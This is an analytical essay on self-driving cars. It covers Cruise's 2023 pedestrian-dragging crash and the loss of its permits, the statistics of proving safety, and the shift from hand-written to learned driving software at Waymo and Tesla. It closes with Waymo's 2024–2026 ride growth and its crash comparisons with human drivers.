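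On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who had stopped in its lane and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software ordered braking about half a second after she entered, and the car was still going 18.6 mph at impact. Cruise called this collision unavoidable in its public statement on the investigations, but Exponent found that the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking as soon as she entered the lane. A human driver could hardly have reacted that fast, but the industry had long advertised faster-than-human reactions as a reason to trust its cars.

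The car stopped less than two seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later it started moving again. The software had recorded a side impact, and its planned response was to pull over out of traffic. Because of an error in its map, it also didn't recognize that it was already in the outermost lane. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped because the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved again.

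By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise's representatives met several agencies that day and tried to play a video of it. Connection problems probably spoiled the video in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence of intent to deceive, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

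California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. It then cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced it would stop funding driverless taxis, because expanding the business would take too much time and money and the market had become more competitive.

### The long tail of rare situations

After investigating its crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault would contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet had driven 10 million miles on public roads by October 2018. If failures occur at a constant rate per mile, a fleet with that much experience would have had a 37% to 90% chance of never encountering the problem. Cruise had a reason to prefer a low estimate,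 but even if the true rate were several times higher, ordinary road testing could easily have missed the fault.

A simple example shows why such faults slow progress. Suppose a car can fail in 10,000 ways. The most common failure happens once every 1,000 miles, the second most common once every 2,000 miles, the third once every 3,000, and so on down to the last, which happens once every 10 million miles. Engineers fix them in order, starting with the most common.

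| Types fixed | Share of failures removed | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 102 |
| 10 | 30% | 146 |
| 100 | 53% | 217 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 434 |
| 5,000 | 93% | 1,443 |
| 9,000 | 99% | 9,490 |

On average, the first ten fixes each remove 3% of the original failures, the next ninety about 0.25% each, and the nine hundred after that about 0.025% each. To reach 500,000 miles between failures, the engineers must fix all but 20 of the 10,000 types of failure.

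Developers also have to find these rare situations. At the 25,000 miles a day that Waymo was driving in July 2018, a fleet would meet the thousandth type about every 40 days and the last type about every 400 days. Seltz-Axmacher described the same difficulty at Starsky, where new examples of situations the model could not handle became harder to find as the model improved.

The example assumes that real failures follow this neat pattern and that each fix repairs only one type of failure. Either assumption may be wrong, but the second matters more. Hand-written rules tend to need separate repairs, whereas a model that learns from examples can sometimes improve in situations nobody has listed. This is one reason companies later changed their methods.

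Koopman's analysis raises a similar doubt about how rare Cruise's situation was. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect a car to keep track of a pedestrian through such a collision. But the car had detected her stopping in a live traffic lane with the Nissan approaching, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other. A cautious driver would slow down at that point, even without having seen someone thrown from one lane to another. The exact sequence was extremely rare, but a general rule to slow down near a stranded pedestrian might have prevented the worst of the harm. The number of rare situations that need separate handling therefore depends partly on how general the software's responses are.

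### The miles needed to prove safety

A company can fix faults faster than it can prove that few remain. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a policy research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the death rate per mile. Under the constant-failure-rate model, a fleet's chance of driving n miles without a death is exp(−nF). To be 95% confident that its death rate is below F, the company needs n to be large enough that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of doing so well. So it sets exp(−nF) equal to 0.05, which gives

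n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many miles cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is below a given level. The number of miles is about three divided by that rate, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars must drive 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

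That is also the easiest version of the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of having none and passing. A fleet ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. If deaths occur, or if a company wants to show that its cars are safer than people by a certain margin, it has to drive much farther. RAND found that tests based on injuries or crashes take fewer miles, because these are more common than deaths.

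| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures observed | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. That injury rate is twice the reported human rate, but two could easily be bad luck, and many injuries in human-driven cars go unreported.

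Driverless Future, a website about the industry, objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The correction raises the requirement to 291 million miles, which changes little. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises a more serious objection. It points out that nobody would put a car on the road knowing only its mileage. Engineers already have evidence from the car's design and earlier tests, so the useful question is how much confidence road miles add. Under this approach, a company with good earlier evidence may need fewer miles, but judging that evidence is difficult.

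Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios and small pilot services, and did not conclude that companies must wait for 275 million miles. Waymo did something close to what they recommended. It reached 10 million miles in 2018, less than 4% of RAND's minimum, and had driven nearly all of them with people ready to take over. No regulator made it drive the rest before opening in Phoenix. The difficulty of proving safety delayed expansion more than the first launch. A cautious company could open in one suburb on incomplete evidence, but it then had reason to stay small until it had more miles. Miles driven with an old version of the software were also only indirect evidence about a new one.

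### The cost of running a service without drivers

Removing the driver saves a wage, but someone must still help cars that get stuck. Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona and contractors on the streets of San Francisco who could recover disabled cars. How many cars each assistant can serve depends on how often the cars need help and how long it takes to help them each time.

Boss's builders estimated that the car, which won the 2007 DARPA race, might have requested help about once every 18 miles. At 30 mph, that is one request every 36 minutes. If each request takes two minutes, one assistant can serve at most 18 cars, and fewer in practice because requests sometimes overlap. If the cars request help a tenth as often, the maximum rises to 180. Remote assistance therefore costs less per car as the software improves.

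Starsky expected to keep its remote drivers, so it planned for higher costs. According to FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure*, Seltz-Axmacher concluded that investors preferred a $1 billion business with a 90% margin to a $5 billion business with a 50% margin, although the larger business would earn $2.5 billion and the smaller one $900 million. Competitors that promised to remove people entirely raised much more money than Starsky, including about $298 million for TuSimple. Investors favored the more ambitious forecast even though Starsky had already run a truck on a public highway with nobody in it.

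Individual rides were probably not Cruise's main expense. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reported operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, and revenue of less than $500 million. When General Motors withdrew in December 2024, it expected to save more than $1 billion a year, even though Cruise had not carried paying passengers for over a year. Most of that money must have been going on development, testing and overheads. These costs grow with every year of delay, so the long tail and the problem of proof increased them. A company that expected to launch in 2019 had to fund several more years of engineering.

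### Public permission after an accident

By RAND's figures, a fleet as safe as human drivers would still cause a reported injury about every 1.3 million miles. Any company that expands far enough will therefore have to explain an injury to regulators. Uber closed its Arizona test programme within about two months of Herzberg's death, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018). Cruise lost its California permits 22 days after its crash.

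Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound and blamed how Cruise's leaders dealt with regulators. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave misrepresentation as one ground, but it also found that the cars were not safe for the public. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, was separately investigating reports of Cruise cars driving too close to pedestrians. If Cruise had been more candid, it might have kept its permits or lost them for less time, but it would still have had to fix the software. Cruise later faced a $500,000 fine for what a headline beside AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) called lying about the dragging, a harsher judgement than Quinn Emanuel's.

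Both accidents hurt the company responsible far more than its competitors. Waymo opened its paid service in the metropolitan area where Uber's car had killed Herzberg, and it kept operating in San Francisco after Cruise stopped. Even Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. Losing permission explains much of why Uber and Cruise missed their dates, but it doesn't explain why Ford, Lyft and Baidu did.

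### Was it an S-curve?

Seltz-Axmacher gave a different explanation when he closed Starsky in March 2020. He wrote that in 2015 supervised machine learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled, seemed to be improving exponentially. Five years later, each improvement cost exponentially more than the last. He concluded that supervised learning "seems to follow an S-Curve", and he thought the technology would probably level off at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

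His observation about cost does not establish an S-curve, because improvements also get exponentially more expensive under a power law, which has no ceiling. Similarly, in the long-tail example, the first ten fixes remove 30% of failures and the next ninety remove another 23%. Someone paying for the work would feel that progress was slowing under either curve, but further spending still helps under a power law, while it achieves almost nothing near the ceiling of an S-curve.

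California's disengagement reports give one rough test. These are the average miles per disengagement that Waymo and Cruise reported for their test cars:

| Report | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,150 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 28,500 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 41,700 |
| 2022 | 17,100 | 95,900 |

Cruise's figure rose eighteenfold in four years, doubling about every 11 months, with no sign of leveling off. Waymo's nearly tripled and then collapsed in 2021, probably because the company moved much of its testing to the harder streets of San Francisco. Someone who saw only Waymo's numbers in early 2022 might have concluded that the technology was getting worse. The table is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show which company was safer. The companies decided for themselves which takeovers to report, and Cruise's figure was much better than Waymo's in the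 last report before Cruise's crash.

The driverless services are stronger evidence. Seven months after Seltz-Axmacher predicted a limit at Level 3, Waymo opened a Level 4 service to the public. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, on much busier streets, in June 2022. Both services were small, and Cruise's later failed, but neither could have operated for long if the software had stopped improving at a level that needed a driver ready to take over.

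His claim was specifically about supervised learning, and he could reply that Waymo and Cruise also relied on lasers, detailed maps and remote staff. That reply would fit Ge and colleagues' argument that overall progress can continue while individual components level off. The disengagement figures don't show how much each component contributed, but they are evidence against the broader conclusion many readers drew in 2020, that self-driving cars as a whole had stopped improving. The public saw little of the improvement because the cars weren't yet reliable enough to launch in most places.

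Seltz-Axmacher also expected companies to lose momentum for two years, followed by a few years with almost no investment, and he hoped for another highway test of an empty truck in about five years. Argo's closure fits the first part of this forecast. But General Motors was still spending heavily on Cruise at the end of 2024. In December 2021, TuSimple sent a truck down an Arizona highway with nobody aboard, 21 months after he wrote.

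## 2020 to 2026: from hand-written driving software to learned models

When Seltz-Axmacher closed Starsky in 2020, he thought the machine learning methods of the time were near their limit. Over the next six years, Waymo and Tesla made progress largely by changing their methods. In 2020, a typical self-driving car used learned models to recognize objects, but engineers wrote most of the rules for how it responded to them. By 2026, learned models also chose the car's path.

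### The four-stage design

The older software handled driving in four stages. Perception turned sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. Prediction estimated where each object would go over the next few seconds. Planning chose a path and speed for the car, using rules and scores that engineers had written. Control turned the path into movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

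Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van. Perception lists a bicycle 30 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres a second. Prediction gives a 70% chance that it will swing out around the van. Planning applies one rule about how much room to leave a bicycle and another about when the car may cross the centre line. Control then eases the car to the left. If the car passes too close, engineers can check each stage's output and find which was wrong.

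The weakness is that each stage receives only a summary from the one before. Uber's software failed this way in Tempe. Each time it changed Herzberg's label, the prediction stage no longer had her earlier positions. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, gives a milder example in a post translated in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Some chickens are waiting to cross a road, while some geese are only standing beside one. If the perception stage reports only "birds, not moving", the planning stage can't distinguish them. Engineers could add an entry for the birds' intentions, but only if they realized it was needed.

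Errors also accumulate. If perception, prediction and planning each make one serious mistake per 1,000 miles, the car makes one about every 333 miles, unless a later stage compensates. Improving one stage can make the car worse for a while, because engineers tuned the next stage's rules to the old version's output. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the many small modules of the early years "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale.

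### Imitation and end-to-end networks

Imitation learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. Engineers record people driving and have a neural network output a path for each recorded situation. Training then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to bring its path closer to the one the person took, and repeats this millions of times.

Imitation learning avoids Levy and Murnane's objection that a driver can't explain how he makes a left turn. Elluswamy's example is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or cross into an empty oncoming lane. Most people could quickly choose, but a programmer would struggle to write a rule that weighed the size of the puddle against the view of the road ahead.

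A network trained only to imitate good drivers has few examples of trouble, such as a car that has drifted halfway out of its lane. A small steering error therefore puts it in a position its examples don't cover, where it may make a larger error. Waymo met this problem with ChauffeurNet, an early system that learned from more than 30 million examples. The company's engineers added artificial examples of cars colliding or leaving the road, according to vionwinnie's *Architecture Overview*, an online guide to self-driving systems.

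An end-to-end network also removes the boundaries between the stages. It takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration, and engineers train all of it together. The part that processes images therefore learns to detect whatever helps the car drive well, even if engineers have no name for it.

Learned models make it harder for engineers to find out why the car did something. The network may also learn a coincidence instead of a cause. By Elluswamy's count, it must reduce about 2 billion pieces of input, mostly from 30 seconds of video, to two outputs. He has the network also produce a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words, which engineers can inspect to understand the car's behavior.

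### Training in simulation

Replaying a recorded drive can't show what would have happened if the car had braked later, because the other cars in the replay carry on regardless of what the self-driving car does. In a closed-loop simulation the other road users react, so the software has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) built two such simulators from real driving data at comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, and used them to train an end-to-end network.

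Simulation also allows reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different actions and receives rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. It can learn from crashes without hurting anyone. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation reduced safety problems by 38% in the hardest scenarios, according to vionwinnie.

Newer simulators are themselves learned models. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system already trained on a huge collection of ordinary videos (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's simulator can generate camera and lidar data (the laser scanning that Stanley and Boss used) for scenes its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also rerun a real drive with a different action, for instance to find out whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first.

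This helps with the long tail, since engineers no longer have to wait 400 days for a fleet to encounter the rarest failure. But the simulated event must also unfold as a real one would. *ReSim* (2025), a paper on driving simulators, reports that models trained only on expert driving tend to generate safe but inaccurate futures. If the software steers towards a wall, such a simulator may show the car missing it. Training against it would teach the software the wrong lesson in the situations where engineers most need simulation.

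### Tesla's version 12

Tesla made the most abrupt change. In early 2024 it began sending customers version 12 of Full Self-Driving. One end-to-end network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets, according to the release note quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Tesla extended the change to highway driving at the end of September, Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*.

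Tesla does not publish its miles between failures, so outsiders rely on the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their drives. The tracker counts a disengagement as critical when the driver takes over for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. For *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted the tracker's data in June 2026 and picked the build of each major version that had the most data.

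| Version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All version 14 builds together | 1,950 |

The figure rose fifteenfold in about four years, doubling roughly once a year. METR estimated a doubling time of 20 months from the same tracker before version 14 existed. The switch from hand-written code to a learned network barely changed the figure at first, from 208 miles to 209. The large gains came in versions 13 and 14. Version 13 needed Tesla's newer onboard computer, so better hardware may explain part of its gain.

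These data are weak. Roth found only 387 contributors, while Tesla offered a free trial of version 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars. The contributors are volunteers who like the product enough to log their drives, and Fortune (2025) reported that the top ones receive weekly recognition. Each driver also decides whether a takeover was critical.

These averages are often based on very few events. In October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical disengagement from just over 4,000 miles of driving. That is about six events, so the true average could plausibly have been between 340 and 2,000 miles. At another point the tracker showed 9,300 city miles for version 14.1, and when the figure later fell, some people concluded that the software had become much worse.

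Roth found little sign of a collapse. Of 17 contributors with usable data on both versions 13 and 14, 12 did as well or better on version 14. But the sample is very small, and it leaves out anyone who had no critical disengagement on one of the versions. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Version 14 is 2.7 times as good as version 13 based on its best-sampled build, and 4.9 times as good based on the pooled figure, which includes the sparse early data.

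Elon Musk drew a more confident conclusion from the tracker in January 2025, writing that "this is what exponential improvement looks like" after highway miles per critical intervention had risen from 85 to 724. Two data points can't show that growth is exponential. Hetzner also pointed out that the older figure included builds from before the highway software changed, and that the city figure had only risen from 21 miles to 40. Those city figures are so far below Roth's averages for all roads that the two analyses may not include the same events.

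Roth extended the trend to predict that Tesla would reach 48,000 miles per critical disengagement around 2031, with a range of 2030 to 2033. Roth estimates that Waymo was at that level when it removed its drivers. The range is too narrow, because Roth also says the uncertainty in the mileage reaches a factor of about 100 by 2032, which is more than six years of progress at one doubling a year. The target is also doubtful, because Waymo first removed drivers in 2017, when its California cars averaged 5,600 miles between disengagements, and Electrek thinks Tesla needs about 10,000.

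Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, reports that major collisions are 40% to 69% less frequent, depending on the type of road, with the software on than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla concedes that it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and owners may switch the software on when driving is easy. The figures cover only supervised driving.

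### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo measured something narrower, with much better data. Baniodeh and colleagues used the 447,000 hours of driving, which covered 5.6 million miles, all driven by Waymo's safety drivers. In each training example, a model received the road layout and five seconds of recent movement, and had to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. It built each prediction from a fixed set of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from a fixed set of word pieces.

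The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven amounts of computing. The prediction error of the best model at each amount fitted this relation:

L = a × C^b + L∞

Here L is the error, C is the computing used in training, and a and b are constants. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing grows. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. The curve fitted much better with L∞ than without it.

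For example, if b = −0.1 and the error has no floor, each halving of the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much computing as the last. If the error instead starts at 10 and has a floor of 4, then to reach 5, the part above the floor must shrink from 6 to 1, which takes 6^10, or about 60 million, times as much computing.

Training data must grow along with computing. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten times as much computing is best used to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. A 1,024-fold increase in computing therefore requires about 21 times as many examples. Tesla has an advantage here because its fleet, according to Elluswamy, drives the equivalent of 500 years every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, or ten times the data in Waymo's whole study. But Tesla can't collect all of it, and most of it is uneventful.

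A floor on prediction error does not necessarily limit safety. Even a perfect model would have some error, because nobody can know for certain whether the driver ahead will turn, but a cautious car can allow for both possibilities. The team suspects that much of the floor in its results came from limited data and simplified inputs.

To test driving itself, the researchers put the models in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or if the distance it covered was very different from a human driver's. Models trained with more computing power also failed less often. The team warned that the range of computing power it tested, a little over a factor of 100, was too small to establish a power law for driving. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), is less careful. It says developers can begin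 to know "with certainty" that more data and larger models will perform better, and it extends the result to real roads, which the study did not test.

### Fitting a large model into a car

A self-driving car's main driving model must run on board, because a car at 30 mph travels 44 feet in one second and can't depend on a mobile connection to decide whether to brake. A chatbot, by contrast, can run in a data centre and take several seconds to answer.

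Power is limited as well. If an electric car uses a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per mile, it draws 7.5 kilowatts at 30 mph, and adding a kilowatt of computing cuts its range by about 12%. Cost matters most to a company that sells to the public. Roth puts Tesla's sales at 1.8 million cars a year, and at that volume every extra $1,000 of computing per car costs $1.8 billion a year. The software's demands also grow as the computer gets older. Miller reports in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that Musk has admitted Tesla's older computer may never support unsupervised driving, and that Tesla has promised free upgrades to customers who bought the Full Self-Driving package.

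Waymo's solution, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), is distillation. Engineers first train a teacher model that is too large to run in the car, then train a smaller student to reproduce its outputs. The student can learn more this way than from recordings alone. A recording shows only that a cyclist went straight, while the teacher's output might include a 30% chance of a swerve.

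The teachers are versions of what Waymo calls its foundation model, a general model that it adapts to drive, simulate traffic and evaluate driving. The model has a fast part that combines the sensor readings and a slow part that interprets unusual scenes. The slow part is a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, the fast part finds room to pass, but the slow part can suggest turning around. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow to control the car directly and are poor at judging space.

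A separate layer of software then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo argues that a purely end-to-end system lacks this protection because nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't undo a mistake by trying again.

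The two companies' designs differ less than a reader would expect from their arguments. Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end. The main difference is that Waymo's model also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, which the separate layer can use to check a path before the car follows it.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek (2026), and it never adopted lidar for the cars it sells. According to Miller, Musk and Karpathy argued against lidar in 2019 by saying that people drive with their eyes and that road signs, lane markings and traffic lights are designed for sight. They thought lidar gave developers a false sense of progress, because the car would still have to understand what it saw. Musk added that cars that depend on detailed maps fail when the road changes.

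The practical case for Tesla's approach was stronger. In 2019, sensors and computing added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a Tesla and more than $100,000 to the cost of a Waymo car. The cheaper equipment let Tesla put cameras in every car it sold, and by that year it had collected over a billion miles of data, compared with about 10 million for Waymo.

Musk also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe when they disagree and the software has to choose between them. But in a 2021 private message reported by Electrek, he wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He therefore seems to have been objecting to the radar available at the time.

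Waymo replies that each sensor covers another's weaknesses. Lidar measures distance precisely and supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Only cameras can read a sign or see the colour of a traffic light. Waymo's maps store what the road looked like before, so the onboard computer can use more of its processing on whatever has changed.

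Some of Tesla's record supports Waymo's concern. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Miller notes that human eyes also see better in the dark than cameras do, which weakens the comparison with human drivers.

Waymo overstates its case when it says that 200 million driverless miles prove cameras are not enough. Those miles show that a car with lidar, radar and cameras can drive itself safely, but not that a car with only cameras never will, because Waymo didn't try it. The comparison with human drivers has a similar gap, since it shows that vision is enough for a human brain but not that it is enough for driving software.

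### What companies discarded and what they kept

| Part of the older approach | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written driving rules | Mostly replaced; safety checks remain | Replaced by one network |
| Many small models | Merged into a few large ones | Merged into one |
| Lidar | Kept | Never adopted |
| Radar | Kept | Removed from 2021 |
| Detailed maps | Kept | Rejected; uses navigation maps |
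| Simulation | Kept, now partly learned | Kept, now learned |
| Logged miles | Kept as training data | Kept as training data |

Sensors have also become much cheaper. Boss carried more than $250,000 worth of them in 2007, not counting its computers. By 2019 a Waymo car's sensors and computers together cost less than half as much, still far more than a family could afford to add to the price of a car.

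Both companies threw away most of their hand-written software, but they had reason to write it. In 2009, when Google's project began, nobody could have built the systems that later replaced it. Neural networks became good at recognizing objects in images only around 2012. Even Elluswamy grants that the four-stage design may be easier to build and debug at first.

The old software also helped produce the data used to train its replacement. Waymo says its driverless miles now far exceed the miles its staff have driven by hand, and that no amount of simulation or supervised testing can replace them. It could only start collecting those miles once its earlier software was good enough to drive without anyone in the car. Tesla's hand-written versions gave owners a reason to buy and use the system, and each time a driver took over, it marked a situation the software needed to handle better.

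The industry did not need so many companies to build the older kind of system, though it probably needed somebody to do it. Uber, Argo and Cruise each paid to develop their own before giving up.

A company starting today could skip most of the hand-written planning code and begin with a learned model. It would still need driving data, a realistic simulator and a way to prove its cars are safe, and Waymo spent much of its time on these. Waymo says there is no shortcut, but it has an interest in saying so, because a shortcut would make its head start worth less.

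## 2024 to 2026: the growth of driverless taxis and its limits

Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 and 500,000 in March 2026. By then it carried passengers in ten US cities with nobody at the wheel, which was evidence against the view that self-driving cars were a failed promise. Then Waymo stopped announcing new records, and in November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

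### Waymo's weekly rides

Waymo usually announces its weekly rides when the number passes a round figure, so the dates are irregular.

| Date | Paid rides per week | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | 14 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 5 months |
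| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | Unknown |

The slowdown to a doubling time of 14 months and the recovery to 5 probably both come from an imprecise February figure, which Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* gave as "more than" 400,000. If the true number was 440,000, the doubling time was about 11 months before February and 9 months after it. Without the February figure, the safer conclusion is that rides doubled once in the 11 months to March 2026, after doubling every 5 months for the previous two years.

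By that measure, growth slowed sharply. But Waymo added 200,000 weekly rides in the 11 months to April 2025 and 250,000 in the next 11, so in absolute terms it grew slightly faster. Growth had become closer to linear than exponential.

Forecasts that extended the earlier exponential were wrong within a year. In 2025, eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that rides had grown 25-fold in two years and predicted that they would more than likely reach a million a week by early 2026. The actual figure was a little over 400,000.

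Waymo's own target was less ambitious. In February 2026 its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, Claims Journal reported. At the 11-month doubling time, Waymo would have reached about 890,000 by then, so the target was only slightly above the trend. But Waymo looks likely to miss it by a wide margin. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Waymo was providing between 550,000 and 700,000 paid rides a week in late November. That implies a doubling time since March of between 16 months and nearly five years.

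### Did growth stop?

Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, gave no weekly ride figure on its earnings calls in July and October. It may have stopped publishing the number because it had bad news or because it was waiting for a better milestone. Other measures give a more complete picture, though they conflict.

Driverless miles grew the most. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million at the end of March to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 3.9 million a week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). FutureSearch puts the figure for late November at 6 million a week. Growth from 3.9 million to 6 million implies a doubling time of about ten months, as fast as rides had been growing before March. However, the March and June totals cover only five areas, and the November figure may include all 15 of Waymo's cities. Waymo had also already said in the spring that it was driving over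 4 million miles a week, and measured from that figure, the doubling time is about 14 months.

The fleet grew more slowly. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June and 4,488 in November, a rise of 16%. This figure may overstate the fleet's growth, because the June recall covered only cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the November recall also covered the sixth. Some of the additional cars may already have been on the road in June.

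The size of the fleet helps explain the missed target. If 3,871 cars provide 500,000 rides a week, each provides about 130, or 18 a day. At that rate, 4,488 cars would provide about 580,000 rides a week, and a million would require about 7,700 cars. Waymo had raised $16 billion in February, so it probably wasn't short of money. It still had to get the cars built and fitted with sensors, and find places to park and charge them.

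New cities are easy to announce, but their number is a limited measure of growth because a city with 20 cars counts the same as one with 1,000. Waymo served three cities at the start of 2025 and ten in March 2026 (Levin, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Waymo had reached 15 by late October.

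California publishes the best data, because Waymo must report its rides there to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed the filing for July to September 2026. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than in September 2025, a rate at which rides double about every 20 months. But the weekly figure was only 8% above the previous peak, in April, and because July and August were weak, total rides for the quarter were 3% lower than in the previous quarter.

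Waymo's miles in California rose 18% over the same quarter, to 33.3 million, even though rides fell. Most of the extra driving was empty:

| California, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Miles with a rider | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |
| Miles without a rider | 11.6 million | 16.0 million |

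Waymo's cars drove about 85% of the additional miles empty. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or distributed them poorly while freeways were only partly open. Whatever the reason, the national rise to 6 million miles a week doesn't mean that rides rose 50%.

Growth continued in 2026, but much more slowly than in 2024. The filings can't show whether Waymo's growth is nearing the ceiling of an S-curve or has slowed temporarily before the next group of cities grows.

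### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers and updates it every few months. The version covering the 271.3 million miles to June 2026 gives these results:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
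| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo reports the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts are calculated from these. The intervals are based on the assumptions that Waymo's crashes occur randomly at a constant rate and that the human rate is known exactly. The interval in the first row is the widest because three crashes in one period are compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8.

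The human crash rate is the hardest part to get right. Waymo's researchers use police reports from the counties where its cars operate to count the passenger vehicles in crashes, then divide by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. They count vehicles rather than crashes because the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

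Next, the researchers adjust for location by giving more weight to dense districts, where Waymo's cars spend much of their time and where people crash more often. Finally, they assume that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without this step, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. They do not apply it to the serious-injury and airbag figures.

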